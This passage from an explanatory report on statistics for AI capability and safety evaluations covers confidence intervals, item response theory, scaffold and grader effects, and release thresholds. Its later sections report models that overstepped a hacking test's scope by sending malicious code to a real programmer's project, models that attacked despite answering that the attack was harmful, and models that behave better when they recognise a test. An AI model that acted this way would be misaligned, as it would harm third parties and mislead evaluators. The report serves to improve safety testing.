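(Miller's paper gives 969 because it uses a variance of 1/9, which doesn't follow from the stated inputs.) With one sampled answer per question from each model, the requirement rises to about 3,630 questions. Many dangerous-capability evaluations have a few hundred questions or fewer, so a finding of "no significant difference" from the previous model often means only that the test was too small to detect one.

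### Small tests

The basic formula gives wrong results when a test has few questions. For example, a model might get 32 questions right on a 33-question test, the size of Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge.

- The score is 32/33 = 97.0 percent.
- The standard error is √(0.970 × 0.030 / 33) = 3.0 points.
- The 95 percent interval is 97.0 ± 5.8, or about 91 to 103 percent.

No model can score 103 percent, and the lower end is wrong as well. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent marks follow a bell curve. The average of 33 marks close to the maximum doesn't, since it has plenty of room to fall and hardly any to rise. The formula also uses the observed score to work out the standard error, so the closer a score is to 100 percent, the more certain it appears. A perfect score would get an interval of zero width. (Test results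 with no failures at all raise a problem of their own when a developer compares them with a threshold.)

The Wilson method, published in 1927, avoids this by turning the question round. For each possible true rate p, it checks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, using the standard error that would apply if p were true. If the true rate were 84 percent, the standard error would be 6.4 points and scores up to 96.5 percent would be unsurprising. The observed 97.0 is just outside, so 84 percent is ruled out. At 85 percent the limit is 97.2, so 85 percent stays in. Solving for the exact limits gives

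( s + z²/2n ± z√( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96,

which comes to about 85 to 99.5 percent. A developer whose threshold is 90 percent would conclude from the basic formula that the model is above it. The Wilson interval doesn't support that conclusion.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the basic 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. Wilson intervals came close to the stated confidence at every test size.

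A Bayesian method did too. It treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before the test, then updates on the results. For a score of 32 out of 33, its interval is about 85 to 99 percent, almost the same as Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues drew their simulated accuracies from the same even spread, which favors the Bayesian method somewhat. When they tried other spreads, its coverage was generally no worse than the basic formula's and often better.

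They also found that Miller's clustered standard error fails on small tests, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups achieved its stated coverage. Some toolmakers set a minimum test size. The software package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For a single score on independent questions, Wilson intervals are an easy remedy. Ordinary statistical software includes them, and they agree with the basic formula on large tests, so there is little reason to use anything else.

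### Multilevel models

The methods so far treat each test separately. A developer may have results from many models on the same questions, or from one model on several topics with a few questions each. Multilevel models, which statisticians also call hierarchical or mixed models, use all these results together. In a simple version,

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α + β + d,

where p is the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly, α is a baseline, β is the strength of the model and d is how easy the question is. The analysis then has four steps.

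1. It works with log( p / (1 − p) ), the logarithm of the odds, so that no estimate of p can fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent.
2. It assumes that d follows a bell curve with an average of zero, and estimates the width of the curve from every model's answers.
3. It estimates β for each model, allowing for how hard the questions were.
4. It averages p over the whole bell curve of question difficulty, which gives an estimate of generalised accuracy.

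The last step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a model's log-odds of success are 2 on a question of average difficulty (an 88 percent chance), and d has a standard deviation of 2. The model's average accuracy over all questions is only about 78 percent, because the relation between difficulty and success is not a straight line. An analyst who reports 88 percent has made the same mistake as the boss with the microchip plant.

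NIST tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three public tests: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The scores were close to simple averages, but the intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower. The analysis also estimated the difficulty of every question. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates bore little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels, so a tester might check questions with odd estimates for mistakes.

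The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released software for Bayesian models of this kind. AISI's *HiBayES* addresses tests of AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and testers have to work with few tasks. Its main tool is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each topic towards the overall average, and further for topics with fewer questions.

For example, suppose a model gets about 70 percent right overall, and earlier data suggest giving this average the weight of ten questions, seven of them answered correctly. On a topic where the model answers all five questions correctly, the estimate is (7 + 5)/(10 + 5) = 80 percent. On a topic where it answers 90 out of 100 correctly, the estimate is (7 + 90)/(10 + 100) = 88 percent. The topic with the perfect score gets the lower estimate, which seems right because five questions provide little evidence.

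The gains are not always large. When AISI compared two models with HiBayES, it found differences similar to those from ordinary tests, but got a fuller picture of their uncertainty. HiBayES was more useful on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, because models solved some tasks every time and others never, and simple methods work poorly on such data.

Some studies of people need this structure even more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared beginners using an AI model with beginners using only the internet, covered five tasks. Its statistical model pooled results across the tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The researchers also fitted versions without pooling and chose between the participant-level versions by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, which is better than assuming that pooling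 is right.

Narrower intervals depend on more assumptions. Question difficulties have to roughly follow the bell curve the analyst chose, and the topics have to be similar enough that results on one are informative about another. The second assumption is worrying for dangerous-capability evaluations, because if a model is mediocre at most of biology but unusually good at one step in making a weapon, partial pooling will pull the alarming result towards the harmless average. Developers who pool their results should also report the raw count for each topic.

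*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Miller's formulas and HiBayES both assume that the test questions represent real use. Actual users' requests may be quite different, so an interval around the refusal rate on test requests may not contain the refusal rate in real use.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, goes further by letting questions differ in how much they reveal. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with two authors from AISI, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. They counted a safe or truthful response as a pass, and used the formula

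chance of passing = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−a(θ − b)) ).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. When θ equals b, the chance is 50 percent. When θ is one unit above b, the chance is 88 percent for an item with a = 2 and 62 percent for one with a = 0.5. The first item therefore separates strong models from weak ones much better.

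The information an item gives about a model's ability θ is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the model's chance of passing it. When a = 2, this is 1 if the chance is 50 percent and about 0.08 if it is 98 percent, so it takes about 13 items that the model nearly always passes to give as much information as one it passes half the time. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information across items.

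Testers can use this to save money. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen one at a time to suit each model predicted its full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank quickly as tests got longer, and with 50 items, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A developer who can pay for a few hundred questions therefore has little reason to adopt the method for its precision.

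The better reason is that it can show whether a single safety score makes sense. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying ability explained 47 percent of the variation between models, while three explained 77 percent. They called these three abilities refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests did badly on one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Refusing more requests of every kind can therefore raise a model's average safety score, so an interval around that average might be correct but of little use.

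The method can also pick out suspicious patterns, such as a model that fails easy items and passes hard ones. The researchers told models that they were being tested and should be especially cautious. A check for odd patterns caught at least 80 percent of cases when the instruction affected only some items, but 35 percent when it affected every item, because the model then looked like a more cautious one. Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught most of the rest. These models were following an instruction, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

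Item response theory needs a lot of models. Exam boards have thousands of candidates per question, and even 192 models were too few for a stable fit without extra assumptions about the likely values of a and b. When the researchers split the models in half and fitted each half separately, the 25 most discriminating items on one benchmark kept 28 percent of their estimated discrimination in the other half without the extra assumptions, and 68 percent with them. The formula also assumes that a single ability determines the answers within each benchmark. The researchers collected one answer per item at zero temperature, so we can't tell from their data how often a model would respond differently to the same request.

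Safety tests pose another problem for this method. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that scores cluster near the maximum and that benchmarks measure different kinds of harm. If nearly every model refuses nearly every request, few items can distinguish the models.

### Sampling statistics or simulation

The finance critics' complaints about range and variance apply to test scores, but developers don't need the simulations Hertz proposed. A tester already has the marks for actual answers and can calculate their spread with a one-line formula.

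Bootstrapping is the closest method in this field to Monte Carlo simulation. A computer resamples the marks thousands of times and records how much the score varies. Miller considers this unnecessary for ordinary averages. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 draws for each interval, but the intervals were still too narrow on small tests because resampling the same 30 marks adds no information about other questions. For most entries in a system card, it would be enough to report the count, the number of groups and a Wilson interval widened to account for those groups. However, no such interval covers errors that more samples would not remove, such as those caused by a badly chosen prompt.

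## Finding how far the result depends on test conditions

Suppose all 200 questions in a test begin with the same badly worded instructions, which lower the model's score by five points. Testers who asked 20,000 questions with those instructions would get a very precise estimate, but it would still be five points too low, because adding questions doesn't reduce an error that every question shares.

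Wording is the simplest case, because testers can at least imagine picking one at random from all the reasonable wordings. If the choice of wording typically moves the score s by t, and the testers divide n questions evenly among w wordings, then

typical error = √( s(1 − s)/n + t²/w ).

If a model scores 70 percent and t is 3 points, the typical error is 4.4 points with 200 questions in one wording. Increasing the number of questions to 2,000 in that wording reduces the error to 3.2 points. Spreading the original 200 questions over ten wordings reduces it to 3.4 points and requires almost no extra resources.

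Few other test conditions are drawn at random like this. Testers have to choose a computing budget, for example, and readers need to know how much that choice affects the result, which is the point of the finance critics' third complaint.

### Changing one condition at a time

The analyst who moved the machine's working life from three to seven years was running a sensitivity analysis, and testers can do the same with a score:

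1. List every condition that somebody chose, such as the wording, answer format, tools, budget, number of attempts and grader.
2. Give each one a range that a sceptical reader would accept as realistic.
3. Change one condition, keep the rest fixed, and score the same questions again.
4. Rank the conditions by how far the score moved.

Testers don't need the whole test for this. A random hundred questions will usually reveal a shift of 15 points.

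Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected results that can fill in such a table. They tested coding agents on 500 software problems reported on GitHub. Each agent combined a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. They ran each of the twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times. Below, Devstral-2 starts in the nano-agent scaffold and DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, both with one attempt per problem at the temperature their makers suggest.

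| Condition changed | Devstral-2 | DeepSWE-preview |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 63.5% | 34.4% |
| The other scaffold | 34.9% (−28.6) | 31.4% (−3.0) |
| Five attempts instead of one | 76.2% (+12.7) | 52.9% (+18.5) |
| Temperature of zero | 63.8% (+0.3) | 19.2% (−15.2) |

A 95 percent interval for one run of Devstral-2 would be about 4 points either way, but changing the scaffold moved its score by nearly seven times that much.

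The test conditions rank differently for the two models. The scaffold matters most for Devstral-2, and temperature hardly affects its score. For DeepSWE-preview, the scaffold matters least, but changing the temperature nearly halves the score. A developer therefore can't reuse an older model's sensitivity analysis for a new one.

Changing one condition at a time can also miss how conditions interact. Four extra attempts raised Devstral-2's score by 12.7 points in nano-agent, but by 24.9 points in R2E-Gym, where it ran at zero temperature. Once testers know which two or three conditions matter most, they should also change those together.

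### Wording and answer format

In more than 500 test runs of 14 leading models, researchers at Princeton University found that agents often coped well with real breakdowns, such as a service timing out, yet failed when someone phrased the same request differently. The university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that testers reword requests, rearrange the data an agent reads and introduce technical faults, then report how the score changes. Averaging over wordings makes sense for an ordinary safety test, because users will phrase their requests in many ways. An attacker can keep whichever wording works, so a dangerous-capability evaluation should also report the best result from any wording.

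Answer format can completely hide a change in capability. Reed and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI used a SecureBio test in which models have to find what went wrong in a virology experiment. In OpenAI's version, the model had to pick one correct answer from a list. o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59 percent, so a reader would conclude that the new model was no better at virology.

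SecureBio later published a recommended format in which the model must identify all the correct answers. In that format, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version, which would have hidden o3's improvement. Readers could not have detected this possible ceiling from an interval around 59 percent.

In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. In the same report, OpenAI did explain clearly how it turned another multiple-choice test into an open-ended one.

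The harder format can also widen the gap between two models' scores. Suppose every question had five statements to judge, and a model's judgements were independent. A model that judged 81 percent of statements correctly would get all five right on 35 percent of questions, and one that judged 85 percent correctly would do so on 44 percent. A difference of four points per statement becomes nine points per question. Both differences are real, and a report that gives only one should say which.

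In a safety evaluation, the format choice with the largest effect may be whether to ask a model about an action or let it act. AISI examined this after an incident in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the model's record from just before it submitted malicious code to a real programmer's project. They edited the summary that the model reads when its record grows too long, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the programmer was a real person outside the test. Then they either asked the model about the attack or let it carry on in a simulation.

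After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, so a safety test made up of direct questions would have given it a reassuring score. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a further section that told it not to attack cut this to 3 of 25 samples (a 95 percent interval of 4 to 30 percent).

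The result also depended on which question the researchers asked. When they asked whether attacking would cause harm, six of seven models often attacked despite having answered yes. The gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real.

### Repeated runs and extra attempts

AI agents are less predictable than models that answer a single question, because each step depends on the one before. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, two runs of the same agent on the same problem produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). The next sentence began "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the problem. Both runs used zero temperature, a setting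 that in theory makes a model give the same output whenever it gets the same input.

Across ten runs of the same agent, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This part of the error is random, so extra runs reduce it. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, testers need about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

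An overall score can stay nearly the same across runs even when results on individual items change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale. Yet on 16 of the 32 items, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. If one of those items were a step in a cyberattack, a single run might wrongly suggest that the agent couldn't do it.

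The number of attempts also affects what the score means. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran an agent three times on a set of business planning problems. On one group of 32 tasks, the agent solved 39.6 percent in an average run. It solved 18 tasks (56.3 percent) at least once and 7 tasks (21.9 percent) every time. Someone breaking into a network can often retry until something works, so the relevant figure is the share of tasks solved at least once. Someone following laboratory instructions with scarce materials may get only one try, so the average is closer to what they would experience.

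Safety scores also depend on how many attempts are allowed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested models against most kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) by sampling five answers and counting a failure if any was harmful. Under that rule, the model that complied with 12 of 1,000 harmful requests could have a failure rate of up to 5.9 percent if every request carried the same small risk on each attempt. The rate would stay at 1.2 percent if the same 12 requests succeeded every time and the others never did. The original 1,000 answers can't distinguish between these cases, but a second run largely could.

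### Computing budget, tools and surroundings

Testers can measure the effect of a smaller budget without rerunning the test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used the full record of each run to work out what the agent would have achieved had it stopped at a lower limit. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose unevenly with both dollars spent and tokens used. On a defensive test, in which agents investigate security incidents, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results. The attacking agents used the extra money to explore for longer and recover from mistakes, while the defenders' results depended more on finding the right evidence.

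This method can't show how a larger budget would have changed the score. To estimate this, testers should look at the end of the curve. If the score levelled off well before the money ran out, more spending on the same setup would probably add little. If the score was still rising when the testers stopped, it mainly reflects the size of their budget.

Developers may not report the effort that preceded the final run. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's claim that a team of agents had written an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google didn't report how many attempts it took to write it or how often anyone had to restart the work. Google did publish the final run's exact cost and token count, which many similar reports omit.

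Test conditions can raise a score as well as lower it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacking simulated networks succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time when the networks were undefended. When the researchers added AI defenders, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent. Both results are valid, since some real networks have alert defenders and others have none, but a report that gives only the first could greatly exaggerate the danger to a well-defended company.

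### Fine-tuning

DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B, another model in the same study, that was fine-tuned for coding, meaning it was trained further on a narrower set of examples. In R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B solved 23.9 percent of the problems and DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent, each at its suggested temperature. At zero temperature, Qwen3-32B solved 22.3 percent and DeepSWE-preview 19.2 percent. A tester who chose zero temperature to keep the results stable would have concluded that fine-tuning made the model worse.

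Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, so testers may learn little about what people will do with it from the released version alone. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect would not necessarily last after fine-tuning. When a model's weights are public, testers should fine-tune it themselves and report how much data and computing they used.

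### The grader

Most safety evaluations produce far too many answers for people to read, so another AI model marks them. If that grader makes mistakes, the reported rate will be wrong however many answers it marks. Let q be the share of answers it flags as unsafe, a the share of unsafe answers it catches and b the share of safe answers it clears. The true unsafe rate p satisfies

q = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p),

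because the grader flags some unsafe answers correctly and some safe ones by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = ( q + b − 1 ) / ( a + b − 1 ).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

Suppose the grader flags 8 percent of all answers, and is known to flag 80 percent of unsafe answers and 5 percent of safe ones. The true rate of unsafe answers is then (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 4 percent, half the reported figure. In 1,000 answers, 40 would be unsafe, and the grader would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 960 safe answers, for a total of 80.

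If the grader clears 97 percent of safe answers rather than 95 percent, the true rate is (0.08 − 0.03)/0.77, or about 6.5 percent. That two-point change raises the estimate by more than half. The share of unsafe answers the grader catches matters less here. If that share is anywhere from 70 to 90 percent and the grader still clears 95 percent of safe answers, the true rate is between 3.5 and 4.6 percent. Most answers are safe, so a small change in how the grader treats safe answers affects many more results.

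Testers usually estimate the grader's accuracy by having people check a sample. Suppose they check 200 safe answers and the grader cleared 190 of them. The Wilson interval for b is 91.0 to 97.3 percent, which allows a true unsafe rate from zero to about 6.8 percent. With 2,000 safe answers and the same share cleared, the range for the unsafe rate narrows to between 2.6 and 5.1 percent. Both ranges for the unsafe rate treat the 80 percent catch rate as exact. A developer with tens of thousands of machine-graded answers would often learn more by paying people to check another thousand than by generating more answers.

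The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every model. A new model that refuses in a style the grader mistakes for compliance will look worse than the old one, even if both refuse equally often. Testers should therefore check the grader on a separate sample from each model.

Capability tests have grading errors too. The Princeton researchers found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a customer-service test, which made some agents look overconfident when they were right. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success. They advise testers that such errors can distort measures of self-prediction more than they distort accuracy.

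### Why weak elicitation errs in one direction

A poor prompt, a missing tool or a small budget can stop a model from using a skill it has, but can't give it a new one. Elicitation errors therefore don't cancel out, and a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model solves 40 percent of a set of hacking challenges, someone with better software and more patience may get it to solve 70 percent, and the first tester can't tell this from the 40 percent score.

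The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer, a grader can pass a wrong one, and an agent can copy a solution it has seen before. Google didn't report checking whether its agents had copied existing code for the operating system. The bound also applies only to performance under the test's conditions. A model that scores highly on an undefended network may do worse against a defended one, as the results with AI defenders show.

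The same problem makes safety results look better than they should. In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. GPT-5.5 never did, but its reasoning when it held back was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm or the rules, so it might well attack where the obstacles are smaller. Opus 4.8 attacked in 8 percent of runs but often ran out of room for its own record, and the researchers note that longer tests could have produced a higher rate.

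### When a model recognises the test

In the same experiment, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs. The rates for Anthropic's later models were 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Anthropic appeared to have largely solved the problem within a few months.

The later models also said much more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. The researchers could not confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, because the later models may have been better at recognizing the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

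A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share r of runs and always behaves well when it does, and that it misbehaves at rate m otherwise. The measured rate is then

(1 − r) × m.

If testers measure a rate of 1 percent, the rate outside tests is 2 percent when r is 50 percent, 10 percent when r is 90 percent, and 100 percent when r is 99 percent. If they measure zero, the formula gives no answer for models that always recognise the test. Repeating the test 10,000 times would give a very narrow interval around the measured rate, but that interval would not reflect this uncertainty.

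Nobody knows r with any confidence. When the AISI researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the test, it identified a test of alignment in 45 percent of its answers, but it had raised the idea unprompted in 2 percent of runs. With r at 45 percent, the formula would turn the model's 60 percent attack rate into an impossible 109 percent. So either the model mostly worked out the purpose only when asked, or it attacked in some runs even though it had recognised the test. Recognition can also show up in a model's internal states without appearing in its written reasoning, as cheema points out, in which case counting statements would underestimate r.

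Test conditions can also make a model attack more often than it would in real use, because it may decide that its surroundings are simulated and that an attack would hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. The AISI researchers could not tell how it would behave on the real internet. They still recommend treating this kind of misbehaviour as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as part of the exercise, and partly because some models state that they are in a simulation even in real use.

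Testers can vary how realistic a test looks. UK AISI has built software that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models tested with it substantially less often consider that they might be in a test. If a model's misbehaviour rose as the test became more realistic, readers would know that less realistic tests understate it. If it stayed the same, that would be mildly reassuring, though the model might recognise even the most realistic version as a test.

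### What the score is meant to show

It is hard to say which of o3's virology scores reflects its "real" capability, or whether Devstral-2 solves 35 percent of software problems or 76 percent. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that nobody can answer such questions without first stating a theory of what capability means.

Their argument starts from the theory behind ordinary exams, in which

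score = true score + random error,

and the error averages out to zero. This is fairly reasonable for people, who make careless slips in both directions. For an AI model, Jo and Wilson add further terms:

score = capability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

The extra terms don't average out, because the tester usually holds them fixed. Each question typically has one wording, and often the same few people wrote all the questions in a similar style. The tester sees only the total, so a capable model with an unhelpful prompt looks the same as a weaker model with a good one. Rewording the questions helps separate the model's ability from the effect of the wording, but only if the tester assumes that the effects of natural rewordings average to zero. No test result can confirm that assumption, so it has to come from a theory.

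Jo and Wilson applied four measurement theories to seven open models and eight tasks. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But when one model had the same accuracy on two tasks, item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. The third theory breaks performance down into separate skills, and the fourth also lets some skills depend on others. The fourth gave much higher estimates of social reasoning because it could attribute some of the wrong answers to poor general knowledge.

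One objection is that developers need quick, simple tests to guide their work and can manage without a theory. Jo and Wilson accept such tests, but reply that using them still involves assumptions, which cause trouble when the scores later appear in claims about progress or safety. A second objection is that a test only needs to predict real-world outcomes. Jo and Wilson agree that these outcomes matter most, but argue that a clear account of capability helps people see what a test can predict.

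The second objection seems the more important one for dangerous capabilities. A government worried about biological weapons wants to know what a particular kind of person could achieve with a model, not the model's underlying ability in virology. That also has to be defined, which testers can do by describing the person. Suppose the concern is a biology graduate with $1,000 for computing, a month to work and no access to the model's weights. Testers should then use the best wording such a person would find, allow many attempts, stop at $1,000 and leave out fine-tuning. They should also prefer open questions to multiple choice, because the graduate will have no list of answers. If they assumed a different attacker, they would make different choices and get a different score, and both scores could be correct.

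### Conditions without a known range

The finance critics' third complaint applies strongly to AI evaluations. Devstral-2's score changed by 29 points with different software, a detail that a headline figure would leave out, and Reed and colleagues found no developer that fully described its elicitation. Testers who change the scaffold also get a new measurement, whereas changing an input in a financial model only shows what follows from a new assumption.

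The method works less well when a condition has no known range. An analyst can defend three to seven years as the life of a machine because firms have owned similar machines. Wording, answer format and the number of attempts also have defensible ranges, and people can measure a grader's accuracy. For elicitation, the lower end is what the testers tried, but nobody knows how well a model would do with the best possible prompts, tools and fine-tuning. For test recognition, testers can't set r to zero, and even the direction of the bias may be unclear.

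For these conditions, it would be more honest to leave the range blank and state the likely direction of the error, with the reason, than to invent a range. Nawrocki's objection to made-up input distributions would apply in full to an invented range. For Opus 5.5, the entry might read: "No attacks in simulated tests. The true rate may be higher, by an unknown amount, because the model often suspected a test."

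## Comparing an uncertain result with a safety threshold

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, add safeguards or hold the model back, even when the evidence is a range. Suppose experts agree that a model is dangerous if it can complete at least 50 percent of tasks like those in a hacking test. A model completes 20 of 50 tasks, or 40 percent, but the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 27.6 to 53.8 percent, so the developer can't rule out the dangerous capability. If the model had completed 80 of 200 tasks, the score would be the same, but the developer could rule out the capability because the whole interval, from 33.5 to 46.9 percent, would be below the threshold.

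To rule out a capability or failure rate, a developer has to show that it lies below a threshold even after allowing for uncertainty. For a capability, the whole interval has to lie below the threshold. If the whole interval lies above it, the developer has ruled the capability in. Otherwise the question stays open. On the 50-task test, the developer can rule the capability out if the model completes 18 tasks or fewer and rule it in if the model completes 32 or more. Scores from 19 to 31 leave the question open. On the 200-task test, the open scores run from 87 to 113.

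These limits cover sampling error only, so a developer needs good elicitation as well as a narrow interval to rule a capability out.

### Who has to prove what

An inconclusive result leads to release if the developer restricts models only when tests have shown danger, but to restriction if it releases models only when tests have ruled out danger.

The choice matters most for small tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a true success rate of 60 percent on such tasks, and a harmless one has a rate of 40 percent.

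| Tasks in the test | Chance of restricting the dangerous model, if danger must be shown | Chance of releasing the harmless model, if safety must be shown |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 34% | 34% |
| 200 | 83% | 83% |

The columns match because 60 and 40 are equally far from 50. With ten tasks, a developer that waits for proof of danger will release the dangerous model 95 percent of the time, and one that waits for proof of safety will restrict the harmless model just as often. The rule also affects how much developers test, since a company that wants to release its model gains from a bigger test only if it has to prove safety.

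Both mistakes are costly. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, warn that a test which misses a critical capability can lead to seriously risky decisions. They add that an overly strict test can limit a model's benefits for no good reason, and that people may then distrust the test when a real danger appears. A simple rule weighs the two costs. Let P be the chance that the model is dangerous, L the cost of releasing a dangerous model and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restriction is the better choice when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × C, which is the same as

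P > C / (C + L).

If L is 20 times C, the developer should restrict the model whenever P is above about 5 percent. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues tested supplies P, which a confidence interval doesn't. It gives an 8 percent chance that the true rate is above 50 percent after 20 successes in 50 tasks, and a 0.2 percent chance after 80 in 200. So the developer should restrict the first model and release the second. If L were only five times C, the cut-off would be about 17 percent and the developer could release both. Nobody knows either value precisely for a biological attack, but most people would put L far above C.

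Anthropic required proof of safety in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The evidence included stronger results on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers reported that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic did rule out the need for level 4. It also decided that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had not improved enough to need level 3.

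Anthropic had also tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training, some of them without safety training. It took what it called a conservative approach and gave its decision-makers all the scores that any snapshot had achieved. This can make a model look more capable than it is. If five snapshots each had a true success rate of 40 percent on a 50-task test, the best would score about 48 percent on average. The error makes restriction more likely, so it is consistent with a rule that requires proof of safety.

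### Tests too small to find a difference

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. The percentages in the table are examples, and testers usually aim for 80 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a threshold T when the true rate is p, they need about

n = [ ( 1.96 × √(T(1 − T)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)) ) / (T − p) ]²

independent tasks. With a threshold of 50 percent, that is 47 tasks if the true rate is 30 percent, 194 if it is 40 percent and 782 if it is 45 percent. A developer whose model is close to the line may therefore be unable to afford a test that would clear it.

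Tests on people are usually smaller still. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI or with the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

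This result does not show that the AI models made no difference. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher, so AI could have doubled the completion rate. A trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance.

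The individual tasks provide somewhat more information because more people completed them. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Assuming the pooling is sound, a government could rule out that these models reach a threshold set at a threefold increase, but not one set at a doubling.

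### Showing that two models are equally safe

When a developer compares a new model with an older one considered safe, less testing makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely. Equivalence testing removes this advantage of testing less. Testers first choose the largest difference they would accept, called the margin, and conclude that the models are equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference lies within it. They normally use a 90 percent interval, which leaves a 5 percent risk of error at each end. If they only care whether the new model is worse, they can check just one end, which drug researchers call a non-inferiority test.

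The Opus 4 system card reports that, with level 3 safeguards on, the model replied harmlessly to 98.76 percent (± 0.27%) of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic said this was well within the margin of error of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 98.96 percent (± 0.22%). Opus 4's harmful response rate was therefore 0.20 percentage points higher, at 1.24 percent versus 1.04 percent. If the ± figures are 95 percent margins and the two results are independent, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.49 points.

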